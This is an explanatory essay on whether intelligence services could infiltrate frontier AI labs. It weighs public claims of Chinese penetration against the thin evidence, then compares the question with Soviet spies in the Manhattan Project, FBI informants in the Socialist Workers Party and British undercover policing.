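# Could intelligence agencies place people inside frontier AI labs, and would anyone find out?

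## What infiltration would mean, and who says it is happening

An organisation is infiltrated when people inside it secretly work for an intelligence service or report to one. States have infiltrated each other's ministries and weapons laboratories, as well as political movements and companies. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In recent years, a number of researchers, consultants and former officials have claimed that foreign services have already infiltrated these labs or soon will. Most of them mean China, and they say much less about the intelligence services of the labs' own governments.

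An officer is a salaried employee of an intelligence service, whether or not he discloses the job. An agent secretly works for a service without being its employee, and in a lab would most likely be an ordinary engineer or researcher with a genuine career. Insider threat is a wider term for anyone with authorised access who misuses it, whether for a state, a rival or private gain. An engineer who copies files to start a company may do great damage, but he is not an agent unless he is working for a service. Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping other services' spying.

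Infiltration is also only one of the ways a lab can lose secrets. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, told the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 that labs face three main threats. Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* lists them as cyber penetration, insider compromise and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Hackers and distillers can work from abroad, but insider compromise needs a person with access. Much of the public argument conflates the three.

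### Four routes into a lab

Placement means getting a lab to hire or admit someone who already works for an intelligence service. For a research post, the service needs someone who can do research at the lab's level, and such people are scarce. Other jobs require less skill and still give access to the building. OpenAI tells its staff to wipe down whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint.

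In recruitment in place, an intelligence service persuades, pays or coerces someone who already works at the lab. That person has passed whatever checks the lab runs and may have had no intention of spying when hired. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the Journal that the usual approach verifies a person's identity and then trusts what the person does, so it can miss a threat that develops later. OpenAI's training sessions include a scenario in which a spy befriends an employee, also a parent, at a San Francisco playground and turns the small talk to work. Mint does not present this as a real incident.

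Pressure through relatives or dependence overlaps with recruitment, but the target may want nothing from the service. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from their firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) write that intelligence professionals told them the Chinese state escalates such pressure, starting with limits on the healthcare or careers of relatives in China, and that it can end with seized assets, imprisoned family members and intimidation on American soil. A senior researcher at one US lab told them that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born. That figure measures only exposure. People with family in China are possible victims of coercion, and the great majority may never hear from a service. Debts, a dependent career or a damaging secret can give a service the same hold over someone with no foreign ties.

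An informal channel is regular contact between a lab and an intelligence agency that relies on personal ties and leaves no public record. No one involved has to lie about who they work for. A manager might take calls from a former colleague who now works at an agency, and think of it as courtesy or patriotism. The line between legitimate contact and infiltration is hard to draw, because a lab's security team has good reason to talk to the police and counterintelligence officials. Contact begins to resemble infiltration when it carries information or influence that the lab's board, staff or users do not know about.

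### Foreign services and the home government

A foreign service or the home government (that of the country where the lab is based) could in principle use any of the four routes. But a home government can regulate a lab, buy from it, investigate it and ask for meetings, so it can obtain openly much of what a foreign service would have to steal. It also operates under domestic law. Harris and Harris write that US national security agencies do not, for constitutional reasons, spy on American companies, and they conclude that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's advances than Washington does. One former researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and that labs were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to it.

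If that was accurate in 2025, it is mild evidence against a well-informed covert American presence at the time. It would also give the US government a reason to want one. A legal limit on domestic spying doesn't show that agencies have obeyed it.

Those who warn most strongly about foreign spies tend to ask for closer ties between labs and their own government's intelligence agencies. Feith wants the government to supply classified threat intelligence and help with vetting, the checks on a person's identity, history, finances and foreign ties. Harris and Harris want regular intelligence briefings for labs. These measures may be sensible protection against foreign infiltration, but each would add contacts between a lab and its own government's agencies that outsiders cannot see.

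### What a service would want

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting them from the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. A theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. Many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, so a thief would get those too.

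Research methods may be as valuable as model weights, and they are harder to guard. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single algorithmic insight could let an adversary train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in a ten-minute conversation, without taking any files. RAND, an American research institute, also argues in a report on protecting such insights that they are harder to secure, because a lab can keep weights in one protected place, while know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

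That is one reason to expect intelligence services to keep using people even when they can hack. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human spying will become more important as AI spreads, and disagrees with those who think AI threatens the whole trade.

A service might also want to know in advance which model a lab will release next, what it can do and when it will be ready. The lab's home government has as much use for this information as any foreign state, perhaps more, because it would have to deal with the consequences at home. Separately, a service might want to influence a lab's decisions, which doesn't require copying any files. An agent who attends the relevant meetings, or a manager with a friend at an agency, could affect what the lab releases, whom it sells to and which safety concerns it takes up.

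Sabotage is the most speculative item. National security professionals described a scenario to Harris and Harris in which a US lab comes close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all tasks). China copies what it needs, then quietly damages the lab's further work and gives the stolen technology to its own companies. They called this a very real possibility but offered no example.

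### The claims and their grounds

The accusation predates the current AI boom. According to Pirate Wires' *Spy Season*, the investor Peter Thiel faced a strong backlash in 2019 for suggesting that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated Google.

The best-known recent version of the claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in spring 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published that June, he wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with "basically no background-checking". He listed things states have done elsewhere, such as hacking phones and getting inside an atomic weapons programme that had no connection to the internet. He added that intelligence services also plant spies and threaten employees, effectively and at large scale but less publicly, though he gave no example of either.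 The AI case he cited was the arrest of a Google engineer for stealing AI code, which he took to be the tip of the iceberg.

Aschenbrenner's own claim was mainly a forecast that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether he was right, because a successful theft of ideas may leave no public trace. He thought Beijing was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts. His essay also quotes a stronger claim from the investor Marc Andreessen, that China has "fully penetrated" every American lab and downloads their research nightly, but Andreessen introduced this as his own assumption.

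An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company disagreed with many of Aschenbrenner's claims about its security and that the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his departure. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried the story as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

Gladstone AI's report draws on a broader range of sources. Harris and Harris spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, lab researchers and lab executives. They conclude in their summary that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) and that other powers have probably got in as well.

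Dozens of interviewees said that security at the labs was inadequate, and some were specific. A former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that he believed would have let any employee take model weights off the company's servers undetected, and said it went unaddressed for months. The chapter on personnel attributes the judgement that China has penetrated every lab to one former defence official with long counterintelligence experience. It then advises readers to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret the labs have, which is a prudent assumption for someone designing defences but not a finding.

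The public incidents they cite are mostly remote attacks, such as a Chinese group sending deceptive emails to OpenAI staff and hackers obtaining a Microsoft cryptographic key. The Google engineer is the only insider at an AI company on their list. They also cite a former senior intelligence official who described non-public cases of unpublished Google research reaching China, but they don't say whether an insider or a hacker took it. Almost all the sources are anonymous and some passages are blacked out, so there may be better evidence that readers can't check. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* called the report hawkish in tone but noted that it neither endorses nor opposes a national superintelligence project.

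Former officials have since argued this to Congress, largely from motive. At a July 2026 House Intelligence Committee hearing covered in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that anyone at China's Ministry of State Security today would be looking at frontier model companies. This is very plausible, but it only describes where a rational intelligence service would aim. Feith, testifying separately, did name a case, again that of Leon Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026.

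These claims rest on less independent evidence than the number of people making them suggests. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) repeats Andreessen's comparison of lab security to Swiss cheese, which appears in Aschenbrenner's essay, then cites Gladstone as proof. Several other statements are estimates with no stated method. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports at second hand that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90 per cent certain that spies are inside the big labs. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device, though the charge does not accuse him of acting for a foreign state. After the arrest, the security consultant Randy Watt told the Journal's reporters that one catch means half a dozen more. He may be right, but he offered no count to support the ratio.

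There is much better evidence that infiltrators would have the opportunity. In November 2026, NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI staff had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

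### A thin public record

However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it noted reports of other breaches. The two prominent court cases of 2026 are consistent with this finding because the Google conviction concerned documents and the OpenAI charge concerns audio.

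The finding appears to conflict with what lab insiders told Gladstone for its earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024. According to Harris and Harris, those insiders said that state actors were regularly stealing leading models' weights. Both statements can be true, because thefts can happen without being confirmed or publicly documented. The insiders may also have been repeating office talk. One of them cited a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab. Weight theft is also a poor measure of infiltration, because hackers can steal weights without an insider's help and an agent can work at a lab for years without taking any.

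A spy enters the public record only if somebody notices the conduct, connects it to a state, and reports it, and a prosecutor or journalist then makes it public. Any of these steps can fail. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff and the board, but not the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either, and they saw no threat to national security because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach more than a year later from a story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. This was a hack, and the executives may have judged it correctly, but a lab that quietly dismissed a suspicious employee would leave even less for outsiders to find.

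The absence of public cases is weak evidence that the labs contain no agents. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent in a lab has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public knowledge within a few years. The chance of hearing nothing in that time is 90 per cent if there is one agent and 100 per cent if there are none. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely, and then heard nothing, should lower their estimate that there is an agent only from 50 to about 47 per cent. With twenty agents, each as likely to surface and independent of the others, the chance of hearing nothing drops to about 12 per cent. Silence is therefore evidence against a large, careless presence but hardly any evidence against a small, careful one. Nobody knows the real chance that an agent would become public knowledge, and people who are sure that the labs are full of spies, or free of them, have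 in effect assumed a figure for it.

The present record at the labs is not enough to work out that figure. Older cases can give some idea of it, because trials, inquiries and opened archives have shown who was inside, how long they stayed and what gave them away. But these cases are a biased sample, because they include only those that were eventually discovered.

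## Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American, British and Canadian programme that built the first atomic bombs. It combined first-rate research with strict secrecy, and archives opened since then have shown who passed its results to the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from the project, estimates that Soviet agents made up less than 0.1 per cent of its employees. They handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two services ran them, the GRU (military intelligence) and the civilian service that historians call the KGB, although its name changed several times.

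### How three men became agents

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist Party member, fled to Britain when the Nazis came to power. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, brought him to Birmingham to work on the British bomb programme. Later that year Fuchs contacted an exiled German communist and offered information to the Soviets, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, MI5's account of the case. He later said he thought Moscow had a right to know what its allies were building.

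Fuchs was already an agent when Britain sent him to America in 1943, although no Soviet officer had arranged the posting. He worked in New York and then at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He met his courier, an American named Harry Gold, in New York and Santa Fe. Much of what he passed on concerned the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. He kept spying after he returned to Britain in 1946, with at least one pause, and stopped meeting his contact in early 1949, more than seven years after he began.

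Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard student when the project hired him, and he reached Los Alamos in January 1944. That October, on leave in New York for his 19th birthday, he approached the Soviets on his own initiative. He and his college roommate, Saville Sax, went looking for a Soviet agent, and each found one. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* describes the agents as sceptical until Hall showed them what he had. He gave them details of the implosion trigger, and a decrypted cable of May 1945 reports his information on separating uranium, so he was active for at least seven months.

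Hall was a communist, but he said he spied because he feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. Other scientists on the project shared this fear but acted on it differently. Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share information with the Soviets, and Joseph Rotblat resigned.

The army sent David Greenglass, one of its machinists, to Los Alamos in place of a soldier who had gone absent, and he lied to get his clearance, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG). Julius Rosenberg, the husband of Greenglass's sister Ethel, already had a group of engineers working for the KGB. He recruited Greenglass, who shared his politics, in late 1944. Greenglass knew far less than the two physicists, but he supplied a physical sample of part of the bomb's trigger. His known deliveries from Los Alamos fall within about a year.

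Of the three, only Greenglass fits the usual picture of an intelligence service recruiting someone already in place. The other two, who mattered more, volunteered. Money played little part at the start, though the KGB liked to pay even agents who spied out of conviction. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that payment removed any ambiguity about what an agent was doing and raised the penalty he could expect, which made him less likely to confess.

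### Why vetting failed

MI5's own files show that it had information from Germany that Fuchs had been a Communist Party member, and that it repeatedly failed to investigate him properly (Reynolds, 2003, *How atom spy slipped security net*, BBC). The authorities first told Peierls to tell Fuchs, his new colleague, as little as possible. Peierls answered that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what the work was for, and that there was "no half-way house" (Spartacus Educational, *Klaus Fuchs*). Peierls vouched for Fuchs, who got his clearance.

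*What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) finds that Britain put winning the war first and cleared a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs, including Fuchs, whom it would have turned away in peacetime. This was more a choice than an oversight, since very few people could do the physics, many of them leaned left, and the Soviet Union was an ally from June 1941. Most of these scientists are not known to have spied.

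Several American agencies each had some information about Soviet espionage. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, divided the job of detecting it. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, allegedly knew nothing of the Manhattan Project until spring 1943, when a Communist Party official under FBI surveillance inadvertently revealed it. That August, an anonymous letter to the FBI named the senior KGB officer in America and ten others in North America. According to *Venona*, an official history published by the NSA and the CIA (Benson and Warner, 1996), the bureau judged the letter largely accurate but apparently did not pass copies to other agencies until after the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress would discover its budget and cut it. He later testified that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal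 people.

Checks after Fuchs was hired also failed to expose him. In late 1946 the security officer at Harwell, the British atomic research centre where he then worked, raised concerns about him. MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with his handlers.

### Venona and the confessions

The lead that exposed all three men came from Soviet telegrams. In February 1943 the US Army began a small project, later called Venona, to study coded telegrams between Moscow and its missions abroad. The officer who ordered it seems to have been worried about a separate peace between Stalin and Hitler rather than about spies.

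A Soviet clerk turned each word or phrase into a number from a codebook, then added random digits from a printed pad. The sender and receiver had the same pad and were supposed to use each page only once, which would have made the cipher unbreakable. But in early 1942, under the strain of the war, the KGB's printers duplicated more than 35,000 pages. Suppose one clerk adds the pad digit 7 to the code digit 5 and writes 2, dropping the ten, while another clerk, using a duplicate page, adds the same 7 to the code digit 9 and writes 6. Subtracting 2 from 6 gives 4, the same as subtracting 5 from 9. The subtraction cancels the random digit, so an analyst can start working on the underlying code.

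Decrypting Soviet cables was slow work. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner broke into a two-year-old cable that listed the leading scientists of the Manhattan Project. Analysts could not read any of the traffic when it was sent, and most of it was never decrypted. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) gives the readable share of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow as 1.8 per cent for 1942, 15 per cent for 1943 and 49 per cent for 1944. An agent's chance of appearing in the decrypts therefore depended heavily on the year his handlers wrote about him.

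The cables referred to agents by cover names. Some described a scientist in the wartime British team, called first REST and then CHARLES. By 1949 investigators had narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls. Fuchs fitted better, partly because one message quoted a paper he had written. MI5 opened his post and tapped his telephone, but again found nothing incriminating. Using the decrypts in court would have revealed them, so MI5 needed a confession.

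MI5's interrogator, William Skardon, befriended Fuchs over several months and told him in December 1949 that they knew he had spied. Skardon repeatedly let Fuchs believe he might keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and received the maximum sentence of 14 years. The conviction rested solely on his own statements, according to The National Archives in London, and the investigation had produced no evidence of espionage. If Fuchs had kept denying it, he might well have gone free.

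Information from Fuchs soon led the FBI to Gold, whom it arrested in May 1950. Gold's information helped it find Greenglass, who confessed in June and implicated Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass later testified against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, and the government executed both.

Soviet intelligence had also infiltrated the codebreakers. William Weisband, a KGB agent, worked in their Russian section from 1945. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, regularly received Venona material in Washington and knew by late September 1949 that CHARLES was Fuchs. Moscow used his warnings to protect some of its other agents.

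No colleague or security officer at Los Alamos exposed any of these men while they worked there. Their exposure began when a government agency exploited a printing error made in Moscow. A company cannot read a foreign service's cables, so a lab in the same position would depend on its home government to find the agent and then to tell someone.

### Why nobody prosecuted Hall

The government does not always disclose that it has identified a spy. Codebreakers and the FBI identified Hall in 1949 or 1950 from a 1944 cable about his recruitment. The FBI questioned him for three hours in March 1951, but he denied everything and was not charged.

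Benson and Warner think Hall was probably not prosecuted because prosecutors could not make a case without revealing Venona. The Nation disputes this because the Soviets already knew about the codebreaking from Weisband, and prosecutors could have charged Hall with lying to the FBI or put pressure on his wife. The magazine points instead to Hall's older brother Edward, an Air Force officer who designed engines for nuclear missiles. The Air Force promoted Edward soon after the FBI interviewed him in June 1951. In the magazine's account, the Air Force protected Edward because it needed him and his brother's arrest would have ended his usefulness.

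The evidence for that is circumstantial. The Nation obtained Edward's FBI file but cites no order to drop the case, and the Air Force told the magazine that it had no file on him. The comparison with the Rosenbergs is also weaker than it looks, because Greenglass confessed and testified against them, whereas nobody confessed in Hall's case. Secrecy and the lack of a witness are enough to explain why Hall was not prosecuted, though his brother's work may have made that outcome easier to accept.

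Hall went on to a career in biophysics at Cambridge. The US government had known about him for some 45 years by the time the public found out in 1995, when the NSA released the cables. Another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, stayed out of public view for 70 years until two historians identified him, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

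### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet programme, thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies that it saved them two to three years. He based this on the strength of Soviet physics and engineering before the war. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls the range plausible but apparently a subjective guess. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, estimated that the information saved two to five years.

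The historian Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether espionage saved the Soviets any time. They checked and rechecked everything the agents sent, partly for fear that it was American disinformation. Having two independent sources for the same design helped them verify it. Gordin does grant that the espionage spared them much uncertainty.

American forecasts are a poor measure of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. Houghton writes that the consensus in Washington gave 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, so the first Soviet test, in 1949, came almost four years early. But some of that gap reflects how badly Americans underestimated Soviet science rather than the effect of espionage.

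The Soviets could also have used the material better. Their leaders were slow to act on it. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he offered them as suggestions in meetings and seminars, according to an account of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The other physicists then did the research themselves.

### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

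The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked against Germany and, for most of the war, against Congress and the American public, but it failed against the Soviet Union, which had agents inside the project. An AI lab that restricts publication and warns staff not to talk to reporters may likewise keep its rivals uncertain about its work but do little to stop an agent who already has access.

Ideology is a less likely motive now than it was for the atomic spies. In the 1940s the Soviet Union had admirers among educated people all over the world, and no state has that kind of following among AI researchers today. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that nationalism and money will matter more, and names the belief that software should be open to all as another motive. It argues that money was a weak motive for atomic spies because the penalties included death, while someone who steals from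 a company risks much less. Hall's reasoning, however, doesn't depend on communism. A researcher who thought it dangerous for one country to control the most powerful AI could pass on secrets as Hall did, or leave the project as Rotblat did.

AI labs rely heavily on foreign-born researchers, as the Manhattan Project did. Fuchs was a refugee, but Hall and Greenglass were Americans, so a ban on foreigners would have missed both of them and kept Peierls out of the project. After Fuchs's arrest, MI5 intercepted the communications of several scientists, including Peierls. Kassimeris and Price show that the suspicion damaged the careers of people who had done nothing wrong. Peierls's wife, Genia, foresaw this suspicion. She wrote to Fuchs in prison that others would now suspect his colleagues, "because if you could, why not they". The United States went further with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born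 aerospace engineer. It deported him on unproven allegations of spying, and he then built missiles for China.

The largest difference is in what a spy can steal. The Soviets had to find and mine uranium and build reactors to make plutonium before they could use the bomb design that Fuchs and Hall had given them. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without repeating its training, and needs only enough suitable chips.

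*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying matters less if progress comes mainly from building larger systems with known methods, because there would be few decisive ideas to take. That is reasonable for ideas, but it largely passes over the theft of a model's weights, which would give a thief the result of the money spent on a larger system. The thief would still have only one model, which newer ones would soon overtake. To keep up, a rival would need either repeated thefts or the methods and judgement of the people who built it, and the essay is right that a researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing is very hard to steal. Chips partly take the place of uranium, because a country short of them could copy a model in an afternoon and still be unable to run it for many users or train its successor.

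## Undercover agents in political movements: the FBI and the London police

The Soviet agents at Los Alamos worked for a foreign power inside a closed laboratory. In the decades after the war, American and British security services and police placed people in political parties and protest groups in their own countries, where infiltrators sometimes made up a far larger share of the members. Most of these groups let almost anyone join, so they resemble an AI protest group more than a frontier lab. But these cases show how governments have treated domestic organisations they distrusted. Lawsuits and inquiries also forced the authorities to count their infiltrators, including many whom nobody had caught.

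### Informants in the Socialist Workers Party

The fullest count of informants is for the Socialist Workers Party (SWP), a small American Trotskyist party, and its youth wing, the Young Socialist Alliance. The FBI, which is both a police force and the main American counterintelligence service, investigated the party from 1940 until the Attorney General ended the investigation in 1976. The party sued the government in 1973 and won damages in 1986. The ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Socialist Workers Party v. Attorney General of US* (1986), gives a total of about 1,300 FBI informants between 1960 and 1976. They were agents, not officers, and many were paid to report regularly.

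About 300 of these informants were members of the party or its youth wing. The other 1,000 were outsiders in useful positions, such as a janitor who searched a branch's rubbish and a hospital employee who supplied dozens of members' and relatives' medical records.

| Year | Informants among SWP members | Informants among Young Socialist Alliance members |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 52 of 466 (11%) | 9 of 115 (8%) |
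| 1965 | 49 of 497 (10%) | 11 of 377 (3%) |
| 1970 | 30 of 550 (5%) | 58 of 850 (7%) |
| 1972 | 33 of 859 (4%) | 83 of 1,367 (6%) |
| 1976 | 19 of 1,000 (2%) | 41 of 1,185 (3%) |

In the early 1960s, about one in ten members of the Socialist Workers Party was reporting to the FBI, whereas Soviet agents had been a tiny fraction of the Manhattan Project's staff. The infiltration was also cheap. The FBI paid its informants on the party a total of about $1.7 million over 17 years, or roughly $100,000 a year.

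The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, examined the use of informants across the country. Its report, *The Use of Informants in FBI Domestic Intelligence Investigations* (1976), describes both informants the FBI sent into groups and existing members it recruited. Mary Jo Cook was one of those sent in. The FBI recruited her in 1973 to join the Buffalo chapter of Vietnam Veterans Against the War, and she understood that she was to keep the group calm as well as report on it.

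In June 1975 the FBI had more than 1,500 domestic intelligence informants. In 1972 it also had 7,402 "ghetto informants", such as shopkeepers and barbers, who were supposed to report signs of unrest in Black neighbourhoods. The FBI used informants in 85 per cent of the domestic intelligence investigations that government auditors sampled, and electronic surveillance in 5 per cent.

The bureau also recruited inside private companies. In 1940, after talks with the army and navy, it began to develop confidential sources in defence plants to guard against espionage and sabotage. By September 1942 it had 23,746 of them in 3,879 plants, about six per plant. It cut the programme back after the war but kept it until 1969. The programme is a closer precedent for a government having sources inside its own country's AI labs than anything in the SWP case, and many people would accept its purpose.

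### What the informants did

The FBI encouraged its informants in the SWP to befriend leaders and seek office, because more senior informants learned more. About 55 held offices or committee positions in the party or its youth wing, including posts as secretary, treasurer and branch organiser. One served on a national committee, and three ran for public office as the party's candidates.

From these positions they could slow the party down. An informant who ran a branch for many years periodically told the bureau that the branch was making no effort to recruit, and an internal memorandum credited this informant and another with suppressing recruitment. At least two others followed FBI instructions to argue for lower dues.

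Informants also handed over about 12,600 documents, some 7,000 of them private, such as membership lists and financial records. One informant worked in a local office for ten years and opened all the mail. Edward Heisler, a Chicago member, had keys made to the office so he could return at night for papers he couldn't take during the day. In Denver, Timothy Redfearn burgled the party's headquarters in 1976 and showed the stolen files to his FBI handler, who did not keep them because the party's lawsuit was under way. Redfearn went to prison for the burglary.

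Over about 30 years, none of this led to an arrest for a federal crime. The court found no evidence that any informant had reported planned or actual espionage, violence or terrorism by the party. One informant told the bureau that the party expelled members who advocated violence.

Infiltrating violent groups achieved more. Nicholas Katzenbach, a former Attorney General, testified that informants in the Ku Klux Klan had been a principal factor in stopping repeated violence in the 1960s, and the Church Committee described informants whose reports led police to stolen dynamite and helped convict murderers. But it also described a Klan informant who set up a rival Klan organisation with help from the FBI, which wanted to split the existing Klan. The new group attracted nearly 200 members, and a state police official testified that at a rally he had heard the informant call for killing Black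 people.

### COINTELPRO

The FBI also used informants' reports in COINTELPRO ("counterintelligence program"), a set of secret operations to disrupt domestic political groups. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) traces it to 1956, when Supreme Court rulings had made it hard to prosecute communists. The FBI began with the Communist Party USA and later added programmes against the SWP, white supremacist groups, Black organisations and the student New Left. It approved 2,370 actions in all. It carried out 1,388 operations against the Communist Party and 46 under the SWP programme.

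In many of these operations, an informant reported a quarrel or weakness, FBI staff exploited it from outside, and informants then reported the effect. In 1969, for instance, the bureau learned that Paul Boutelle, a Black member who had been the party's candidate for Vice President, had complained of racism in the party. It sent him an anonymous letter full of racial abuse that appeared to come from fellow members. Informants reported that he read it out angrily at a meeting but would stay in the party. After a second letter he began missing meetings, and the bureau counted the operation as a success.

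Other operations worked through people outside the party. An anonymous letter led the employer of a party organiser in Newark to tell him to give up politics or lose his job. In New York, the party wanted an alliance with the followers of Malcolm X, and the FBI told informants in the party to antagonise them.

The FBI could not show that it had told anyone outside the bureau about its programmes against the Socialist Workers Party, Black organisations or the New Left. Some Attorneys General and other officials had received hints about its other two programmes, but none is known to have asked for more information. So part of a government can infiltrate an organisation in its own country without the ministers who are supposed to control it knowing.

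### How the programme came out

On 8 March 1971, peace activists stole the files from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers. Most of the burglars kept their identities secret until 2014. One of the stolen documents carried the words "COINTELPRO-New Left" without explanation. The FBI concluded that the burglary had compromised its disruption programmes and formally ended them on 28 April.

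The public still did not know what "COINTELPRO" meant. Carl Stern, a reporter at NBC, asked the FBI for documents and sued under the Freedom of Information Act when it refused. In December 1973 he obtained the order that had ended the programmes. It named the "SWP Disruption Program", which was the first public sign that the FBI had run a programme against the Socialist Workers Party.

By then the party had filed its own lawsuit. In February 1974 the FBI told the party that the programme had been meant to alert the public to the party's nature, an answer that Judge Thomas Griesa later called "grossly deceptive". Documents showing what the bureau had really done followed in March 1975. The FBI hid its burglaries for another year, even from the government lawyers defending it in the case. Its staff had broken into party offices at least 204 times, mostly in New York between 1958 and 1966.

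The informants' names were even harder to get. In 1977 Griesa ordered the government to show the party's lawyers 18 informants' files. The government released four, but the Attorney General refused to hand over the rest, and Griesa held him in contempt of court. An appeals court overturned the contempt ruling, and a retired judge read the remaining files and summarised them without names. The party eventually received $264,000 in damages, including $125,000 for the use of informants, but it did not learn most of the informants' names from the case.

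Party members had correctly assumed for decades that the FBI was working against them, but they were much less accurate about particular events. In their original complaint, they blamed the government for three burglaries between 1971 and 1973 that the FBI had not committed, and they did not mention the long series of burglaries that it had committed.

The party was also poor at finding informants. In 1976 the FBI produced files on seven informants whom the party had already identified. If all seven were members, the party had identified about 2 per cent of the 300 members who had been informants since 1960. It may have known of others, so this is not a proper detection rate, but it suggests that many informants can easily stay hidden. If each of twenty agents had a 2 per cent chance of exposure, instead of the 10 per cent assumed earlier for illustration, the chance that all of them escaped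 notice would rise from about 12 per cent to about 67 per cent. A lab might do considerably better than the party at finding agents, because it has security staff and computer logs that the party lacked.

The figure is low partly because the FBI was gathering intelligence rather than building criminal cases. The Church Committee points out that such investigations almost never end in a prosecution, so informants rarely have to appear in court, where the group would learn about them.

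### Undercover police in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Special Demonstration Squad in 1968 after a protest against the Vietnam War turned violent. The squad belonged to Special Branch, which handled political policing and shared much of the squad's reporting with MI5. The FBI relied mainly on informants, but the squad used police officers who lived under false names, usually for several years. The squad closed in 2008. The National Public Order Intelligence Unit, which started in 1999, did similar work across the country. The two units together deployed at least 139 undercover officers, who reported on more than 1,000 groups.

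For much of the squad's existence, an officer would take the name and birth date of a child who had died, so that anyone who checked would find a genuine birth certificate. A police investigation, Operation Herne, reported in 2013 that 42 of the squad's 106 known cover identities had definitely or very probably come from dead children. The officer then rented a room, claimed a job that explained his absences, and made himself useful to the group.

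An officer who used a dead child's identity could be exposed by the child's death certificate. In 1976 members of Big Flame, a small socialist group, became suspicious of a man who called himself Rick Gibson. They found the real Gibson's death certificate and confronted the impostor, who then disappeared. He had already held a senior post in another campaign, the Troops Out Movement.

Some officers had long sexual relationships with women in the groups they were watching. Bob Lambert fathered a child with an activist in the 1980s and later left them both. She learned who he was only in 2012. John Dines lived with Helen Steel, an environmental campaigner, under the name John Barker. After he vanished in 1992, she searched for him in public records and found that the real John Barker had died as a boy. It took her years more to establish that Dines had been a police officer. In 2015 the Metropolitan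 Police apologised to seven women and accepted that the relationships had been abusive and had violated the women's human rights.

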